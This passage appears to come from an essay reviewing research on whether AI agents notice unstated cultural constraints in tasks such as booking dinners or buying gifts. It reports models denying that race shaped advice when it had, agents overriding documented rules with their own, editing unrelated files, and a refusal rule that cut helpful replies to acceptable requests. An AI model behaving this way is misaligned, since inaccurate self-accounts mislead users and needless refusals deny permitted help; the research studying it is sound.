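If a model has relevant knowledge but doesn't use it, writing that knowledge down before answering should help. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had one model read the situation and write the norms that apply, and a second model read both and write the answer. They trained only the first model, on 1,290 examples. In the main comparison, the answering model was Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters.

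The study measured coverage, the share of answers with at least one claim that matches a recorded norm. Its questions came from two collections, SafeWorld and CultureBank.

| What happened before the model answered | SafeWorld | CultureBank |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.4% | 81.3% |
| The model reasoned in general terms | 57.6% | 77.1% |
| An untrained copy of the same model wrote norms | 75.4% | 69.8% |
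| A trained 9-billion-parameter model wrote norms | 76.8% | 81.6% |

On SafeWorld, the small model did far better after reading norms that a copy of itself had written, so it must have had much of the knowledge already. Most of the gain came this way, without training or a bigger model. General reasoning helped much less, which again suggests that a prompt should specify the step to take.

On CultureBank, answers got worse when an untrained model wrote norms first, though part of the drop may reflect the scoring, which gave zero whenever the norm-writer failed to produce usable norms. With a trained norm-writer, coverage was still no better than for direct answers, although a larger share of the claims matched the record (28.1% against 17.2%). When two people checked answers to 50 SafeWorld questions, coverage was 51% for direct answers, 73% with the trained norm-writer and 75% with an untrained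 one that had seen three examples. Zhang and colleagues therefore showed that writing norms first can help, but not that their training was necessary.

Another difficulty is that coverage gives an answer credit for mentioning a norm. An agent that has just read "Muslim guests avoid pork" can easily repeat it and still book the steakhouse. NormAct offers better evidence about actions. Giving Gemini a norm that a small model had written from the picture raised its compliance from 21.6% to 50.2%. But when Zhao and colleagues hid the picture from the small model, so that it wrote the norm from the goal alone, Gemini satisfied both goal and norm in only 15.8% of trials, compared with 19.5% with no help. A norm that ignores the scene may therefore be worse than none.

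The same remedy can help with translation. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model could pick the right meaning of a culture-specific expression from a list and still mistranslate the expression. In a preliminary test, several models translated better when they first listed such expressions and explained them.

### How far the likeness to people goes

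In some ways the models behaved like the people in the director task. They often had the knowledge but didn't reliably use it, and like Wang and colleagues' students, they did better when the instructions spelled out the inference. Outside culture, *SimpleToM* (2024) reported a similar "jarring gap" between models' ability to infer what a character in a story knows and their ability to use that inference when predicting or judging behaviour. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) defines such a gap as accuracy on questions about a mental state minus accuracy on questions that require using it. A gap near zero can mean that a model is good at both or bad at both; for example, a model that knew neither the user's country nor the units used there would have no gap.

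The models resemble people less in why they make errors. In NormAct, the main problem seems to have been noticing, which was easy for people in the director task. In CAPRI, the models defaulted to metric units for temperature and dollars for prices, which is more like a collection of separate habits than a point of view.

Miao and colleagues produced the basic gap by having models answer without first writing out reasoning such as "he is French, so Celsius". Researchers can't switch off that step in people. Nothing in CAPRI suggests that large models find the step hard when they can write it out, and a developer can close much of the gap by adding a line to the prompt.

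CultureLens shows the opposite of an egocentric error, because the models relied too little on the cultural knowledge available to them and too much on a sentence in the prompt. A host who had lived in Jakarta for years might well trust his own experience over a guidebook that told him to open presents at once. Llama mostly repeated the sentence it was given, even though it had the right custom available.

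## Missed cues in multi-step tasks

Most of the tests so far gave a model one question or one short scene. An agent on the dinner errand also has a budget to keep, a delivery date to meet and pages of products to compare. If agents make mistakes the way people do, they should miss more constraints as these demands increase, especially when the option that best fits the request also breaks a constraint. Several tests of agents in simulated shops, offices and towns offer evidence on these two predictions, though less directly than would be ideal.

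### Shopping for a clock

CASA, the 2024 benchmark behind the clock example, tested web agents on imitations of an online shop and a discussion forum. Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate 1,225 requests and 622 web pages for 17 countries, and had three native speakers from each country check the norms.

In one scenario, the user explicitly asks for something that breaks a norm, such as a loudly ticking clock for a friend with a new baby. The agent passes if its reply mentions the norm. About half of the 1,225 requests are of this kind, and the rest ask for something acceptable, such as a baby blanket. In the other scenario, the user asks only for a gift, and the shop page lists about four products, all of them clocks. The agent fails if it picks one.

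Only the request for a gift tests whether an agent can infer an unstated constraint. Whether the agent should correct a user who specifies a clock is a separate question. Of the 622 web pages, only the 284 shop pages test this inference. The other 338 are forum threads that contradict a norm, so they mainly test whether an agent believes what it reads. In one of these cases, the user has heard that Chinese people avoid giving clocks and asks for an alternative. GPT-4 read a thread arguing that clocks are harmless and suggested a clock with a personal message.

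The best-known result comes from requests that name the thing that would violate a cultural norm. The table shows how often GPT-4o mentioned the norm when responding to these requests.

| How GPT-4o received the request | Shopping | Forums |
|---|---|---|
| In a chat | 18.1% | 57.1% |
| In a chat, described as culturally aware | 27.4% | 64.1% |
| As a web agent | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| As a web agent, described as culturally aware | 8.8% | 15.9% |
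| As a web agent, with a rule for refusing | 15.3% | 31.2% |
| As a web agent, with the rule and two sensitive examples | 25.7% | 50.9% |

The other models of the time did no better as agents. All five off-the-shelf models noticed fewer than 10% of violations in each setting, except GPT-3.5, which noticed 12% in the shop.

The drop from 57% to 8% may not be an effect of load alone. The agent had a cluttered page to deal with, but Qiu and colleagues also changed several other things between the two setups. In the chat, GPT-4o was described in one line as a helpful assistant and could answer however it liked. As an agent, it had a long list of permitted actions, two worked examples with no cultural content, and an instruction to issue exactly one action. When asked for a clock, it typed "clock with loud ticking sound" into the search box, and the judge scored only that action. The agent hadn't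 bought anything yet and might have raised the problem later.

The last two rows of the table are the best evidence about load, because the agent still had the web page and the list of actions. The new rule allowed the agent to stop and explain itself if a request broke a cultural or social norm. With that rule and two examples of sensitive requests, GPT-4o noticed more violations in the shop than in an ordinary chat, and most of the gap on the forums closed. So the page and the list can't explain most of the original difference, which seems to have come from how the agent interpreted its job. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the examples also showed the agent what to look for. Describing the agent as culturally aware, without a rule, hardly helped in the shop. Wang and colleagues' students likewise gained little from being told to consider the director's perspective.

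The rule made some models less helpful with acceptable requests. GPT-4 detected 32% of violations in the shop, up from 5%, but its rate of helpful replies to acceptable shopping requests fell from 91% to 72%.

On the pages that listed only forbidden products, GPT-4o chose one 46% of the time. The same rule and examples lowered this only to 32%, perhaps because the rule was about inappropriate requests, and asking for a gift isn't inappropriate. The 46% is also hard to interpret because Qiu and colleagues didn't report how often the agent chose something from a page of suitable blankets. An agent that chose a product about half the time, whatever was on sale, would get the same score. An agent can also avoid violations by making no progress on the task. After Qiu and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 cultural questions, it chose forbidden products on only 7% of the shop pages, but the harmless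 replies from their trained models included many pointless searches and early exits.

CASA can't show whether an agent is more likely to choose a clock when it closely matches the literal request, because every product on the page is a clock. A test would need to offer tea and pens beside the clock and vary how well the clock fits the request. CASA also tested models that are very old by late-2026 standards. GPT-4o could complete only 9.6% of ordinary tasks on websites of this kind, so it had trouble using the websites as well as following the norms.

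### A day in a simulated town

*LiveCultureBench* (Pham, Qu et al., 2026) tests agents over a simulated day in a town of 1,000 residents, whose ages, jobs and nationalities come from Melbourne census figures. The model under test plays one resident at a time and has a plan for the day, such as balancing work with a busy social life. It moves around, talks to people, makes phone calls and orders food, for up to 30 steps. Gemini 3 Pro plays the other residents, with instructions to tempt the tested model into breaking norms where they plausibly can. Gemini 3 Pro also scores every step for progress on the plan and for norm violations.

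All the models tested, from the Gemini 2.5, Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Ministral 3 families, followed fewer norms when dealing with people from several cultures than when everyone came from one culture. They completed about as much of their plans in both cases. Pham and colleagues conclude that models often put completing the task before cultural appropriateness.

This comes closest to testing competing demands over a long task. Only the norms of the tested resident's own nationality count, whoever else is present, so mixed company adds people to deal with but no new rules. At home, residents mostly meet relatives who share their culture, while offices, restaurants and shopping malls bring different cultures together. Each place also has its own norms. The models followed more norms in apartments and parks than in offices, restaurants and malls, which could be because of the company or because some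 norms are easier to follow. A steady rate of goal completion doesn't show that the models broke norms in order to complete their goals, because a model that overlooked the norms would produce the same figures.

The setting also differs from the dinner booking in whose norms matter. A model playing a Vietnamese resident has a profile that gives its nationality, and it has to behave as a Vietnamese person might. The agent booking dinner acts for a user in Oslo and has to work out what other people need.

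Then there is the question of how far to trust the judge. Pham and colleagues compared it with human labels on 200 examples. When it reported a violation, it was right 87.9% of the time, and it caught 90.9% of the violations that people had marked. That is good for such a subtle task, but the first figure depends on how common violations are:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of cases that are violations, r is the share of violations the judge flags, and f is the share of innocent cases it flags. If half of the 200 examples were violations, the published figures imply that f is about 12.5%. If only one case in 20 in the town were a violation, just 28% of the cases the judge flagged would be violations. Pham and colleagues don't suggest that violations are that rare. Even a fairly inaccurate judge can rank models correctly if it makes similar mistakes about all of them.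 But the judge may well be more accurate on some cultures' norms than others, which would distort comparisons between cultures.

They tried to deal with the judge's uncertainty by drawing several judgments about the same step until the set was likely enough to contain one that a person would accept. In their tests, the error rate stayed below whatever limit they chose. For a yes-or-no question, though, a set containing both answers meets that standard without deciding anything, so it is more useful as a signal that a person should look at the case.

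### The right amount in the wrong format

*WorldBench* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests office work instead of social life. It has 1,600 tasks in seven languages for eight settings, since British and American English count separately. Each task belongs to an invented person with a job and a home town, such as a stock controller at a pharmacy in Cardiff. The agent works with that person's spreadsheets, letters, calendar and mail. Local annotators checked that each task was realistic, and people wrote the original examples in each language rather than translating them from English.

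An agent succeeds only if it produces the right result and leaves every unrelated file unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 49.2%, just ahead of GPT-5 at 48.8%. Gemini scored 58.4% in American English and 38.6% in Chinese. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

None of this measures whether an agent follows norms of behaviour, but one type of error resembles Miao and colleagues' finding about units. In a variant of an Italian task, the agent had to state an unpaid balance in a reminder letter. It found the correct amount but didn't write it in the Italian style, 1.250,50, so the letter failed. Ranaldi and colleagues inspected 400 failed attempts and attributed 6.8% of the English failures to the wrong local conventions, compared with 21.4% of the failures in other languages and 26.9% of those in Chinese. Agents also failed more often outside English, so the difference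 per task was larger than these shares suggest.

These agents had to infer very little, because the prompt named the user they were acting for, and both the instruction and the files were in the local language. Gohari Sadr and colleagues found that Persian wording helped models follow Persian etiquette, but in WorldBench, agents given a request in Italian didn't reliably use Italian punctuation.

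Success also fell as tasks got longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 60.6% of tasks that needed two actions and 35.1% of those that needed five. Competing demands could explain the drop, but so could the greater number of chances to slip. A 60.6% success rate over two actions corresponds to getting each one right about 78% of the time. At that rate an agent would complete only 29% of five-action tasks (0.78⁵), so Gemini did slightly better than a constant error rate would predict. These results therefore don't suggest that each action got harder as the tasks grew longer. For all nine models, the published scores fall by almost exactly the same number of points with each extra action, which makes them look more like a fitted trend than raw counts.

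The most common error, accounting for 24.6% of the inspected failures, was editing a file that looked like the right one. An agent that had to update the 2024 budget, for example, might change the 2023 budget as well. Each task came with 15 to 20 of these decoys. The result gives some support to the idea that close matches attract errors, but Ranaldi and colleagues didn't run the same tasks without decoys. The clock is also more dangerous than the 2023 budget, because it is the best match on the page, whereas the 2023 budget matches the request less well than the right file does.

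### A colleague who suggests the wrong day

*SocialCC* (2025), by Wu, Lian and colleagues, contains 3,060 human-written scenarios covering 60 countries. The person whose practices matter is often absent, as the guests are when the agent books their dinner. In one scenario, Jim from Thailand and Sasha from Morocco are planning work with Mary, who is Dutch and not part of the conversation. The model under test plays Sasha, and another model plays Jim with instructions to cause trouble.

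Jim first proposes working on 27 April, which is King's Day, a national holiday in the Netherlands. The judge notes whether Sasha sees a problem. Jim then asks whether everyone would be comfortable with that date, which tests whether Sasha knows about the holiday. Finally, he presses for overtime on the holiday, and the judge looks at whether Sasha finds a schedule that also suits Mary.

GPT-4.1, the best of the 14 models, reached its goal and respected the absent person's culture in 57.7% of conversations. In 42.0% it reached the goal but ignored the culture. For GPT-4o the figures were 49.3% and 50.4%. Jim had already hinted that something was wrong, and another date would often have suited everyone, so the models often didn't have to choose between respecting Mary's culture and meeting the deadline. The conversations were also short, so models can miss this kind of constraint even when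 they aren't overloaded.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models have more cultural knowledge than they use. This holds for GPT-4o, which had the relevant knowledge in 60.7% of scenarios but spotted the problem unprompted in only 44.8%, but not for GPT-4.1, which spotted the problem in 69.2% and had the relevant knowledge in only 58.1%. A model can evidently spot a problem without having the relevant knowledge. In some cases, models avoided giving chrysanthemums to a Dutch patient because of the flowers' association with death in China, without having the knowledge that the Dutch also associate them with mourning. This was partly luck, since the same reasoning would rule out chrysanthemums in places where nobody minds them.

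Jim's proposals are tempting in roughly the same way as the discounted clock, because agreeing with him is the quickest way to settle the schedule. A proper test would compare them with a version in which Jim suggests a harmless date and Sasha might propose the holiday instead. Some of the norms are also rather crude. Mary, for example, might be happy to work on King's Day for double pay. For the last stage, Wu and colleagues used values that more than 80% of a country's respondents had endorsed in the World Values Survey.

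GPT-4o judged all the conversations, including its own. It agreed with human labels more than 88% of the time on a sample of 450.

### What an agent could have worked out

An agent can miss a cue only if one exists, so it matters how often an incomplete request comes with enough evidence to complete it. Nobody seems to have measured this for cultural constraints, but one study has measured it for programming. For *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), annotators read 100 real conversations between programmers and coding agents. In 56 of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Users added useful requirements later in those conversations, and the annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of them from what had already happened.

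That estimate is probably high, because a requirement is much easier to find in the evidence once someone has stated it. Some of the evidence also appeared only after the agent had started work and produced errors, and a dinner gives an agent fewer chances to learn that way. Still, if the proportion were similar for the errand, about half of what the user left out would be somewhere in his mail and calendar, and the agent would have to ask about the rest.

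Liu and colleagues then tested whether agents find such evidence. They built 64 software and research tasks with five requirements each, and made sure that an agent could discover every requirement by examining the project. In one task, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a feature that retries the payment. The logs show that a payment that timed out has usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, just as the user in the earlier example hadn't read the prayer note, but customers would soon complain about a double charge.

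Each task was run both with a full specification and with the owner's partial request, with everything else kept the same. GPT-5.6 Sol met all five requirements in 64.1% of tasks with the full specification and in 10.9% with the partial request. Success rates for the eight frontier models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. These figures slightly overstate the problem because a single missed requirement counts as failure. The share of requirements GPT-5.6 Sol met fell from 88.8% to 48.8%.

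Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by all the models they tested and found that 72 involved mishandled evidence. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with its own. In 21, the agent ran a check that showed the problem but did not act on it. In another 10, it followed the owner's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it. Much of this looks like a failure to use information the agent had already found. An agent planning a dinner might similarly note that some guests keep halal and then book a steakhouse that serves no halal food.

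The frontier models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements when they were told to treat the request as evidence rather than as the complete specification. Having agents write a plan first didn't reliably help, because they often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

The research tasks are a better guide than the software tasks to how agents handle cultural constraints. An agent can often see that it has violated a software requirement when it runs the program, but many of the research requirements concerned things like controls and budgets, which it has to read about in the records. With partial requests, the frontier models kept 56% to 81% of their full-specification score on software tasks but only 30% to 66% on research tasks. Cultural constraints are more like the research requirements, since the order for the clock goes through without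 an error message.

### Distance, memory and delegation

In most of these tests, the cue was in the model's context when it acted. On a real errand, the agent first has to open the right email or calendar entry. The information then has to survive any summary of the history, and reach whichever agent carries out the step. If these things happen independently, the chance that the errand respects the constraint through the cue is

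P = P(read) · P(kept) · P(passed on) · P(used)

Suppose the first three each have a probability of 0.9, and the agent uses a cue in front of it 80% of the time. The agent would score 80% on a test that puts the cue in the prompt, but it would get the errand right only 58% of the time. These values are invented because nobody has measured the first three for cultural cues.

Distance is the easiest to study. *CCBENCH* begins to do so by placing its cues in earlier conversations and asking a health question afterwards. One of its norms is that an Afghan patient may hesitate to admit that he hasn't understood, out of deference to the doctor. To isolate distance, researchers would have to change only the cue's position. The agent could read the email signed "Datuk" either just before writing the invitation or 13 steps earlier, with the same restaurant reviews and product pages in both versions.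 Any extra mistakes in the second version would then be due to distance and not to the amount of material. Comparing short attempts with long ones, as Ranaldi and colleagues also did, can't show this, because an agent that has gone wrong takes more steps.

Researchers have studied memory more, but mostly in settings that make the agent's task easier. *LUDIUS* (2026) follows a household robot through simulated weeks and gives it records of earlier events, but it states the local norms it tests. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) leaves the norms unstated. In it, small models talked to characters from five cultures who would grant a request only if the model behaved properly. After each conversation, the model received a score for its manners and could write down what it had learned, such as to present business cards with both hands.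 Models with these notes generally did better in later conversations, including in unfamiliar situations.

That is encouraging, but the notes contained rules that the model had already identified as important, with the help of a score that most hosts wouldn't get after a dinner. Software may summarise an email thread before anything has made the title "Datuk" matter, and so omit it. The experiment deliberately left out deleting and compressing memories, so it can't show how often such details disappear.

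Delegation may be the most serious problem of the three, and none of these studies tested it. Suppose the main agent reads the whole thread and asks a second agent to "find a handsome desk gift under $60, delivered by Tuesday". The second agent buys the clock. Nobody told it that the gift was for visitors from Malaysia, so it hasn't ignored anyone's perspective, and a prompt to consider the recipients would help only if it could ask who they were. Participants in the director task could at least see which slots were closed. The main agent made the mistake here when it wrote the instructions, before it had seen any products or had any particular reason to think about clocks.

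## When to act on a guess, when to ask, and the risk of stereotyping

An agent that finds the prayer note still doesn't know what the guest eats. It could book the ribs restaurant anyway, book a halal restaurant and say so in the invitation, ask somebody, or pick a restaurant that works whether or not the guest keeps halal. The best choice depends on how likely the guest is to keep halal and how bad each mistake would be.

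### From a cue to a decision

Suppose 5% of the people a company entertains keep halal. Some mention of Friday prayers turns up in the mail or calendar for 60% of those guests, and for 3% of the others, since some people pray on Fridays and eat what they like. Out of 10,000 guests, 500 keep halal, and the cue appears for 300 of them. It also appears for 285 of the other 9,500. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

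P(halal | cue) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.03) = 300 / 585 ≈ 51%

The cue is 20 times as common among guests who keep halal as among those who don't, but the probability that a guest who shows it keeps halal is only slightly above 50%, because so few guests keep halal to begin with. In a group where 45% keep halal, roughly the Muslim share of Kuala Lumpur's population, the same cue would raise the probability to 94%.

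To choose an action, the agent also needs costs. The ones here are as invented as the percentages: 100 for a violation, 20 for openly assuming a practice the guest doesn't have, 5 for asking, and 2 for quietly choosing a menu that suits everyone. If p is the probability that the guest keeps halal, the expected costs are:

| What the agent does | Expected cost | At 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the possibility | 100p | 51.3 |
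| Openly assumes the guest keeps halal | 20(1 − p) | 9.7 |
| Asks | 5 | 5 |
| Quietly chooses a menu that suits everyone | 2 | 2 |

Without the quiet menu in the last row, ignoring the possibility is better than asking only when 100p is below 5, which means p is below 5%. Openly assuming is better than asking only when 20(1 − p) is below 5, which means p is above 75%. Between 5% and 75%, the agent should ask. If the quiet menu is available, by the same comparison it is the best choice from 2% to 90%, and asking is never best.

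These thresholds depend heavily on how much harm each option does, which nobody has measured. A guest whom hosts have often wrongly taken for observant might rate the harm of an open assumption at 100 too, and the agent would then have to be 95% sure before assuming was better than asking. If the quiet menu meant a dull dinner for everyone and its harm were rated at 6, asking would be better at any probability.

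The quiet menu is more attractive for groups. If each of six guests independently has a 5% chance of keeping halal, the chance that at least one does is 26% (1 − 0.95⁶), even before the agent has seen any cue.

### Which constraints have a quiet option

When choosing a menu or a gift, an agent can usually find an option that works whether or not its guess about someone's culture is right. If it sends tea instead of a clock, nobody learns that it made a guess. It can also schedule a factory tour for Friday morning so that the tour doesn't clash with prayers.

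Every greeting is formal or casual to some degree, so the agent cannot avoid choosing a register. It has to decide whether being too formal or too casual would be worse, or ask the user, who can usually say in a few words how he addresses the guest.

An agent that quietly plans around guests' possible religious restrictions should still tell the user what it has decided. Otherwise, a user who has promised his visitors ribs might find out at the table that there aren't any. The agent can include a line in the plan such as "no pork on the menu, and plenty to drink besides wine", so that he knows what to expect without any discussion of anyone's religion.

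A line in the invitation asking all the guests about dietary requirements singles nobody out and is probably little trouble. Asking one guest whether he is Muslim is more awkward. Asking also may not help, because the user may not know the answer, and a guest brought up to decline favours may say that anything is fine. Some questions even defeat their purpose, as when a host asks visitors whether a clock would remind them of death and so raises the subject he wants to avoid.

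### The objection that these guesses are stereotypes

The calculation starts from how many people like this guest keep halal, which is close to what many people mean by a stereotype. The objection goes like this:

1. The agent treats Ahmad differently because of what other people with his religion or name do.
2. He has no control over what those people do.
3. People are entitled to have others judge them by their own conduct, even when a guess based on their group would usually be right.
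4. So the agent wrongs him by acting on its guess, whether or not the guess is correct.

A better reply to the argument is that the agent can't avoid assuming something. If it books the ribs restaurant without considering what the guests eat, it assumes that they eat what the user eats. Replying that the guess is accurate doesn't answer the argument, because the third premise allows for that.

That reply is convincing for the quiet menu. Everyone gets the same food, and the first premise is barely true because Ahmad's name or religion affected the choice of restaurant but not how anyone treated him there. The reply is much less convincing if a waiter serves only Ahmad a plate marked "halal".

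Expected costs also don't show how the mistakes are distributed among guests. Every host who follows the same rule will guess wrong about a secular man called Ahmad but not about one called Erik. An average cost of 20 per mistake may seem acceptable to each host, even though Ahmad bears it at every dinner.

### What models infer from race and names

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, tested how far a user's identity changes a model's advice. They generated about 120,000 requests for recommendations of American universities and neighbourhoods and sent them to seven models. Some requests gave no hint of the user's race, some stated it ("keep in mind, I am Black"), and some only suggested it, through dialect or by mentioning something that models associate with a group. They then looked up the share of students or residents of the user's race in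 each recommended place.

Stating a race changed the models' recommendations a great deal, except for White users. Mentioning something associated with a group had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had very little. The researchers then had the user ask whether race had influenced the advice. The answer was almost always yes if the user had stated a race, except for White users, but it was yes at most 7.7% of the time if the user had only hinted at one.

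When GPT-4o recommended neighbourhoods without information about the user's race, the areas were on average 12.5% Black. When the user had revealed being Black, the figure was 15.9% if the model denied taking race into account and 35.6% if it admitted doing so. The denials were therefore wrong on average, but race affected those recommendations much less than the ones where the model admitted using it.

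Kantharuban and colleagues don't conclude that models should ignore identity. Someone who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" presumably wants their identity to affect the answer, while someone who mentions volunteering for a charity may not. Ignoring race also didn't produce neutral advice. White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race, while other users had to reveal theirs to get advice that suited them equally well.

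Even when users wanted personal advice, it could be narrow. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to people who said they were Black contained only 7.8% of the Black residents of the three cities tested. An agent makes a similar mistake if it learns that a guest is Malaysian and always books the same satay restaurant.

Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, tested first names alone. They took 900 popular names from 30 countries, began each prompt with "My name is" and the name, and asked general questions about food, clothes and traditions. They used another model to judge whether each reply presumed that the user came from the name's country. Adding the name raised the share of replies that did so from about 0.1% to about 5% for clothing, and from 6.1% to 9.8% for traditions. The rates varied widely between countries, and Japanese and Korean names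 were among those with the strongest effects.

The judge disagreed with human labels 9% of the time, which is higher than most of these rates. But it almost never flagged presumption about clothing when there was no name, so it wasn't flagging presumption indiscriminately.

The models also favoured some countries over others when several shared a name. Their suggestions for "Jun" leaned towards Japan in 19.5% of replies, China in 10.1% and the Philippines in 2.8%. Pawar and colleagues also asked models to list the countries a name might come from and then pick one. For 92.5% of the Canadian names, the models listed Canada but picked another country, often the United States, a pattern the researchers call flattening.

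If a model has to name one country for a man called James, the United States is a sensible guess, because far more people called James live there than in Canada. But giving only one answer drops the possibility that he is Canadian. The same happens if an agent writes "guest is American" in its notes, since later steps will have no sign that Canada was possible. Writing "probably American, possibly Canadian" would keep that information.

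The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues) compared six ways of signalling a user's identity, including names, across seven models, and found that the choice of cue could change the conclusions about bias. So results for first names may not hold for a prayer note or an email signature.

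### Evidence about a person and evidence about a group

A first name is evidence about a person's group. A receipt for the ribs he ordered last year is evidence about his practice. The difference shows up in the mathematics. If a cue e is informative about a practice H only because it suggests membership of a group G, then

P(H | e) = P(H | G) · P(G | e) + P(H | not G) · P(not G | e)

This probability is an average of two rates, so it can't exceed the higher one, which is normally the share of the group that keeps the rule. According to Pew's survey, 17% of American Jews keep kosher. If an agent knows only that a guest is an American Jew, it should therefore estimate a 17% chance that he keeps kosher. Given the downsides described above, it should ask him or quietly provide a kosher option, but not openly assume that he keeps kosher. Evidence about the practice itself, rather than group membership,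 can raise the estimate above the group's rate.

A guest called Ahmad might come from a Muslim family but be secular and eat anything. If the agent finds that he ordered pork ribs on his last visit, it should give his name almost no weight. But the evidence has to be about whether he eats pork. A receipt for wine would show only that he drinks, and some Muslims who drink still won't eat pork. If the agent decides from the wine that he "isn't observant" and orders him the ribs, it is relying on another stereotype.

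Suppose the note about Friday prayers is about Erik Hansen, a Norwegian who converted to Islam ten years ago, and that one in 1,000 men with names like his keeps halal. If the agent assumes, as in the first example, that such a note is 20 times as common among people who keep halal as among people who don't, it gets odds of 20 to 999, a probability of about 1.96%. That is just below the 2% at which the quiet menu becomes worthwhile, so the agent doesn't act on the note and Erik gets pork.

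The mistake is reusing the ratio from the first example, where the 3% of other guests with a prayer note would mostly have been Muslims who don't follow the food rules. Very few men called Erik Hansen are in that position. If the note appears for only one in 10,000 of the Erik Hansens who don't keep halal and 60% of those who do, it is 6,000 times as common among those who do, and the probability that a guest with that name and a prayer note keeps halal is 86%. An agent that treats the name and the note as separate pieces of evidence will therefore give the note too little weight when it is most informative.

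An agent could make the opposite error with Ahmad. His name and a prayer note both suggest that he is Muslim, so if the agent gives each full weight, it counts much of the same evidence twice.

The distinction between practice and group isn't perfectly sharp. The prayer note is about something the guest does, but not about what he eats. It is therefore better evidence about his diet than his name is, but weaker evidence than a remark about what he ate yesterday. If Erik writes "halal for me, please", there is no need to guess from his surname.

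### Correcting the user

An agent can act on a cultural guess without mentioning it only if the user has left the choice open. If he asks for a ticking clock for a friend in China who has just had a baby, the agent can't send tea instead without disobeying him. CASA, the benchmark that example comes from, rewards an agent for mentioning the norm against giving clocks, though some users would find that patronising.

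Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. A one-line warning before the purchase doesn't do this, since the user can still buy the clock, and the warning mainly protects the friend, who had no say. An agent that refused to buy the clock to spare the user embarrassment could more fairly be called paternalistic.

A warning can still be a bad guess about the user. He may know that his friend collects clocks, or he may be Chinese himself, in which case the agent has openly assumed that he doesn't know a custom he grew up with. Suppose we rate the harm of an unneeded or unwelcome warning at 2 and that of an offensive present at 20, which is less than for a violation of dietary law. If the user would heed the warning, the agent should give it whenever there is more than a 10% chance that he doesn't know about the taboo and the friend would mind. The chance seems to be that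 high for a first order from a user who has shown no sign of knowing, but not for a user who has already explained that his friend collects clocks.

CASA is therefore right to reward telling the user about the norm, at least in the cases it tests, but its criterion is too lenient about how the user is told. "Some Chinese families associate clocks with funerals. Shall I still order it?" mentions the norm, and so does a refusal with four paragraphs on Chinese customs, but only the first lets the user complete the order with a one-word reply.

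### How often agents ask

In the range of probabilities where asking is best, it matters whether agents do ask. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and removed or blurred part of the goal, the context, or the constraints on what the agent was allowed to do. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that assembles a model's context and carries out its tool calls), for a total of 20,160 runs.

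| What the agent was missing | Asked a question | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Context, such as which file to use | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| The constraints | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% |

With full instructions, agents completed 77.0% of tasks and obeyed the constraints in 98.7%. Removing the constraints therefore did not stop them from finishing, and they almost never asked. Unlike a missing goal, which soon leaves an agent stuck, a missing constraint gives it no obvious reason to stop, since the steakhouse will accept the booking whether or not anyone in the party can eat there.

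Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that asked with the average result of the same system on the same task with full instructions:

J′ = (1 − C) · J + C · F

J is the run's actual result, C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, and F is the average with full instructions. For missing constraints, estimated compliance rose only from 4.7% to 9.4%, and the share of runs that both finished and complied rose from 0% to 3.2%.

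Asking can still be useful. When agents did ask, their estimated success rate was 64.8%. If every agent had asked, the same formula would give 76.5%, the rate agents achieved with full instructions. This estimate is optimistic, since it assumes each question brings out everything the agent needs, but it shows that the gains were small because agents rarely asked.

The constraints were technical, such as not opening a file of private credentials, and the researchers sometimes changed the tool descriptions as well as the request. An agent may then have had little reason to suspect a rule, just as a host without a prayer note has little reason to think of halal food. The 4.7% therefore doesn't measure how often agents ignore evidence, and it may not apply to dinners.

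How often the model asked depended heavily on the harness. When constraints were missing, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 25.7% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in none in another called OpenClaw. A developer who wants an agent to check with its user before ordering a gift may be able to make it do so much more often by changing only the harness.

An agent can ask too many questions, and a test's scoring can obscure this. *π-BENCH* (2026) gives agents 100 office tasks with requirements that a simulated user hasn't stated. The best model, GPT-5.4, resolved 67.0% of these requirements without waiting for the user to supply them. An agent gets the same credit for asking a focused question about a requirement as for meeting it directly, and it loses no points for needless questions. An agent booking a dinner would therefore score very well if it asked whether to consider each guest's diet, title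 and festival calendar, even though most users would find it quicker to book the dinner themselves.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, sets out how the company intends them to behave. An unofficial *Glossary* of the document defines "background desiderata" as implicit standards that a response should meet even if the user hasn't stated them and might not mention them. These include much of what the dinner errand requires, including conditions the user never thought about. The same *Glossary* describes autonomy as people's right to make informed decisions about matters within their own life and purview, so the guest, not the user, should decide what the guest eats. This description also supports warning the user about the clock more than refusing, because a warning informs the user's decision without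 taking it away.

Anthropic's January 2026 text also warns against reading requests too liberally, and says Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But the wording of "Book dinner for our visitors" is not ambiguous, so an agent could follow that advice and still not think to ask whether the visitors eat pork.

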